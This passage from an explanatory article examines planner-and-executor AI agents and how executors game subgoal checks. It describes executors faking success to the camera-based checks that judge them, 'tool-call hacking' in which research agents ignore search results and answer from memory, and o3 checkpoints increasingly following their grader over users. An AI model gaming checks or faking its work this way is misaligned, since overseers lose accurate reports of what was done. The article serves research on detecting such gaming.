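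Larger errors in the subgoals sharply reduce success. Lu and colleagues replaced a share of the item names in the subgoals with other names, and kept the replacements fixed through training and testing. With a quarter of the names replaced, success fell from 56% to 9%, below the flat agent's 28%. With all of them replaced, it fell to 2%. Training the manager on whether the agent achieved the final goal, which was still correct, did not repair the damage. This is evidence against relying on a sound top-level goal to correct bad subgoals, although the researchers introduced the errors deliberately and no worker was gaming the subgoals.

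The manager was much better at working around a worker that lacked skill but did not fake success. When Lu and colleagues replaced the manager with a fixed list of achievable subgoals, success fell to 24%. The trained manager had learned to avoid subgoals that its worker kept failing, which was possible because the check recorded those failures correctly. If the worker had been able to fake success, the manager would have had no failures to learn from.

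### Checks outside a simulator

A text game keeps an exact record of where a cup is, but on a live website or in a kitchen, a person or program has to judge by how things look whether the task was done.

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) evaluates web agents that have a planner and an executor on 104 tasks on real websites. The planner writes subgoals, the executor clicks and types, and a language model judges whether each subgoal is complete. If a subgoal keeps failing, the planner can revise the plan once. The study tested three small models from 2025, all far behind the best current ones, and reported most results for GPT-5-nano.

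Even with plans based on experts' annotations and corrected by hand, the executor completed every subgoal in only 38.5% of plans and succeeded at 36.4% of tasks. About a third of its actions (34.2%) changed nothing on the page. Some errors came from wrongly treating a subgoal as complete, such as entering a postal code and moving on without checking the search result. In another case, the executor was supposed to filter for the "Safety department" but clicked a "Safety" button that led to a page about the company's safety practices.

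The researchers compared 50 completion checks with their own judgment and agreed with 41 (82%). They call this high agreement, which may be true for a single check, but a plan has several subgoals. If each check is right 82% of the time and the errors are independent, all the checks are right in about 55% of three-step plans. The plans that GPT-5-nano wrote in ordinary language averaged 5.5 steps, and at that length all the checks would be right about a third of the time.

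The paper doesn't distinguish false alarms from false passes, a difference that matters for gaming. After a false alarm, the executor wastes time repeating work it has already done, whereas a false pass ends the subgoal before the planner can revise the plan. Revision improved results substantially in this study, but only a failed check can trigger it.

Robots have the same problem when their planners judge success from camera images. Lu and colleagues trace current planner and executor designs to a 2022 system in which a language model issued commands such as "put the Coke on the counter" and a lower-level controller moved the arm. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, announced in September 2025, a planning model called Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 passes each step in ordinary language to an action model, which turns the instruction and camera images into movements. The planning model also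 estimates progress and success from visual input.

The robot claw that hovered in front of its camera could also fool a planner that uses the same camera, however well the planner interprets the image. A second camera at another angle would show that the claw was hovering, and a force sensor in the gripper would show that it was holding nothing. A reviewer should therefore ask which sensors the success detector uses and whether the executor's training reward came from the same ones. Older layered robots, such as the drawing arm with its webcam, had the advantage that they didn't learn to exploit their sensors.

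### The report passed upward

The judge in Aghzal and colleagues' system receives the current web page and the history of actions. In one version, each entry in that history includes the executor's explanation of the action and a description of what the action does, so some of the judge's evidence comes from the executor it is judging. An executor that writes "I am now filtering by department" may get credit for a click that did something else.

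The judge and the executor were also the same model in the main experiments. A model that misidentifies a button while acting may well make the same error while judging. Using a different model as the judge would help, though two models given the same misleading description can still give the same wrong answer.

A reviewer can measure how much the executor's account affects the judge's decisions by running each check twice, once with the full history and once with only the state of the page before and after. If many subgoals pass only when the judge can read the account, the judge is grading the account rather than the result. Some subgoals leave no visible trace, so this test won't work for them. In those cases, the designer could have the system record the action, so that the executor's account isn't the only evidence.

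| System | Who writes the subgoals | What trains the executor | What decides that a subgoal is done |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiPER | The model that acts | The task reward, with small penalties | The model that acts |
| Multi² | A separate planner | Task or progress rewards, plus the parser's reward in two games | The executor |
| SCOPE | A small manager | Imitation, then a program's verdict on each subgoal | A program that reads the inventory |
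| Aghzal and colleagues' web agent | A language model or a person | No further training | A language model that reads the page and the history |

The last column is usually harder to find in a paper than the first, but it matters more for gaming.

### Steps performed for show

An executor can also take steps that look useful but contribute nothing. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this, called *tool-call hacking*, in research agents, which answer questions by searching the web and other sources. Training usually rewards such an agent for a correct answer and for calling its tools in the right format. Neither reward requires the agent to use what the tools return, so it can run a search, ignore the results and answer from memory.

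In Ma and colleagues' clearest example, a search result contained only the word "content" in place of its text. A research agent called DeepResearcher carried on as though it had found the information. The agent trained with their method marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool.

Ma and colleagues also cite how agents choose tools. After they trained a version of DeepResearcher with a wider set of tools, 94.6% of its calls were web searches and only 3.2% opened a page to read it. This evidence is weaker, since an agent might search so often because the search summaries contain the answer. They don't report what share of tool calls were for show, so the size of the problem is unknown.

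Their remedy gives every piece of retrieved text an identifier. After each tool call, the agent must state whether the result was helpful and, if so, cite the identifiers of the text it is relying on. Three equally weighted rewards follow. The first is for valid citations, but it can't show that the agent used the evidence, because any identifier from the list would pass.

The second reward tests whether the agent's verdict depends on the evidence. If the agent called a result helpful, the trainers replace the cited text with something irrelevant and measure the probability of "helpful" again. A drop from 0.9 to 0.3 earns the agent 0.6, and no drop earns nothing. The third reward scores the answer, at first mostly on whether the cited evidence supports it and, as the agent improves, increasingly on whether it is correct.

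A language-model judge gave the new agent scores of 78.0 and 67.2 on two sets of multi-step questions, compared with 67.4 and 61.7 for DeepResearcher with the same tools. Adding a useless tool lowered the new agent's score on a set of biomedical questions from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell further, from 38.9 to 31.8.

These results show better answers, which is only indirect evidence of less hacking. The second reward has its own loophole, because it tests the agent's judgment of the evidence and not the reasoning that follows. An agent could learn to recognize relevant text, label it correctly and still answer from memory.

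The reverse case is more troubling. When the agent calls a result unhelpful, the trainers insert a passage that another language model wrote to look relevant, whether or not it is true. They reward the agent if it then becomes more likely to call the result helpful. This teaches the agent to respond to relevance, but it may also teach it to trust plausible text that is made up.

The agents in this study had no separate planner and executor, but the same test suits an executor that has to gather evidence for a planner. The tester blanks out a tool's output and checks whether the executor's report changes. If the executor reports the same finding either way, it did not get that finding from the tool.

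### Learning the task or learning the check

A recent study by Højmark and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), is relevant to what an executor might learn from having its subgoals graded. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more.

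*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) gives a mathematical account of why traits spread during this kind of training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

The first study reports an observation from a single training run, in which the researchers set up the conflict between grader and user. The second makes a prediction from a model. The two fit together well, but neither tested a layered agent, so what follows is an inference.

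Suppose an executor trains on 100,000 subgoals of 1,000 different kinds, each with its own check. It practices a skill that helps with only one kind, such as finding knives, on about 100 subgoals, but it practices the habit of working out what will pass the check on all 100,000. If van der Weij and colleagues are right, splitting a task into many separately graded subgoals could favor that habit over the individual skills. Layering would then make the executor more inclined to game its checks, when its advocates hope it will do the opposite.

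This may not happen in every design. The habit of working out what the checks accept does harm only where a check can be fooled, because when the checks are accurate it leads to the same behavior as doing the job. General skills such as reading instructions carefully also work across every kind of subgoal, so they should spread too. The inference doesn't apply to layered systems like HiPER, which doesn't grade its subgoals and so gives its executor no subgoal checks to learn to satisfy. It is most relevant to executors like the one in Multi², although Multi² also penalizes its executor for moving far from the behavior it learned from recorded runs, which should slow any such drift.

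A researcher could test this inference by training several copies of an executor with the same total compute but different numbers of subgoal types, and including a few checks that are easy to exploit. If the copies trained on more subgoal types exploit those checks more often, splitting the task has made gaming worse.

### What people gain by reading the subgoals

The best argument for these systems is that people can read the planner's instructions. The neural managers of a few years ago gave directions in a learned representation that nobody could interpret. A person can object to a written subgoal before the executor acts, and an inspector can compare it with the result.

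Reading plans also takes less time than reading actions. The human plans in Aghzal and colleagues' study averaged 3 subgoals, which took the executor about 7 actions to carry out. Plans in a formal planning language, which states what must be true before and after each step, matched the human plans better than plans in ordinary language. They also contained fewer steps with no counterpart in the human plan (15.4% against 29.4%). Stating the expected effect of each step helps an inspector know what they should find.

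Readable subgoals needn't make an agent less capable. Lu and colleagues' language model wrote subgoals that were often hard to follow. When the researchers replaced them with clearer ones, the success rate rose from 56% to 58%. Written subgoals also let Park and Kwon separate planning failures from other failures, which would be difficult with a flat agent.

Reading the subgoals is useful only if they guide what the executor does. They could have no effect, like the searches that DeepResearcher ignored. When Lu and colleagues scrambled the names, performance collapsed, which is good evidence that their worker depended on its subgoals. The HiPER paper has no equivalent test, but a reviewer could run one by changing the written subgoal partway through a task, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the next action changes.

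Even when a subgoal guides the executor, it shows only what the planner told the executor to do. The subgoal "Retrieve the credit card" reads the same whether the executor found the card or just produced output that a poorly written parser accepted. In Kangaroo, hand-written rules got the agent up the ladders by affecting which option it chose, which a person reading a list of its subgoals afterwards could not have done. None of these studies tested whether people catch more gaming by reading subgoals than by reading a flat agent's actions.

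A designer can collect some of that evidence during training by having people inspect the real outcomes of a random sample of subgoals that passed the check. Suppose that, early on, 60 of every 100 subgoals pass, and inspectors find that 55 of those 60 are really done. Later, 90 pass, and inspectors find that 60 are done. False passes have grown from 5 to 30, accounting for 25 of the 30 additional passes, so the executor has mostly learned to satisfy the check without completing the subgoals.
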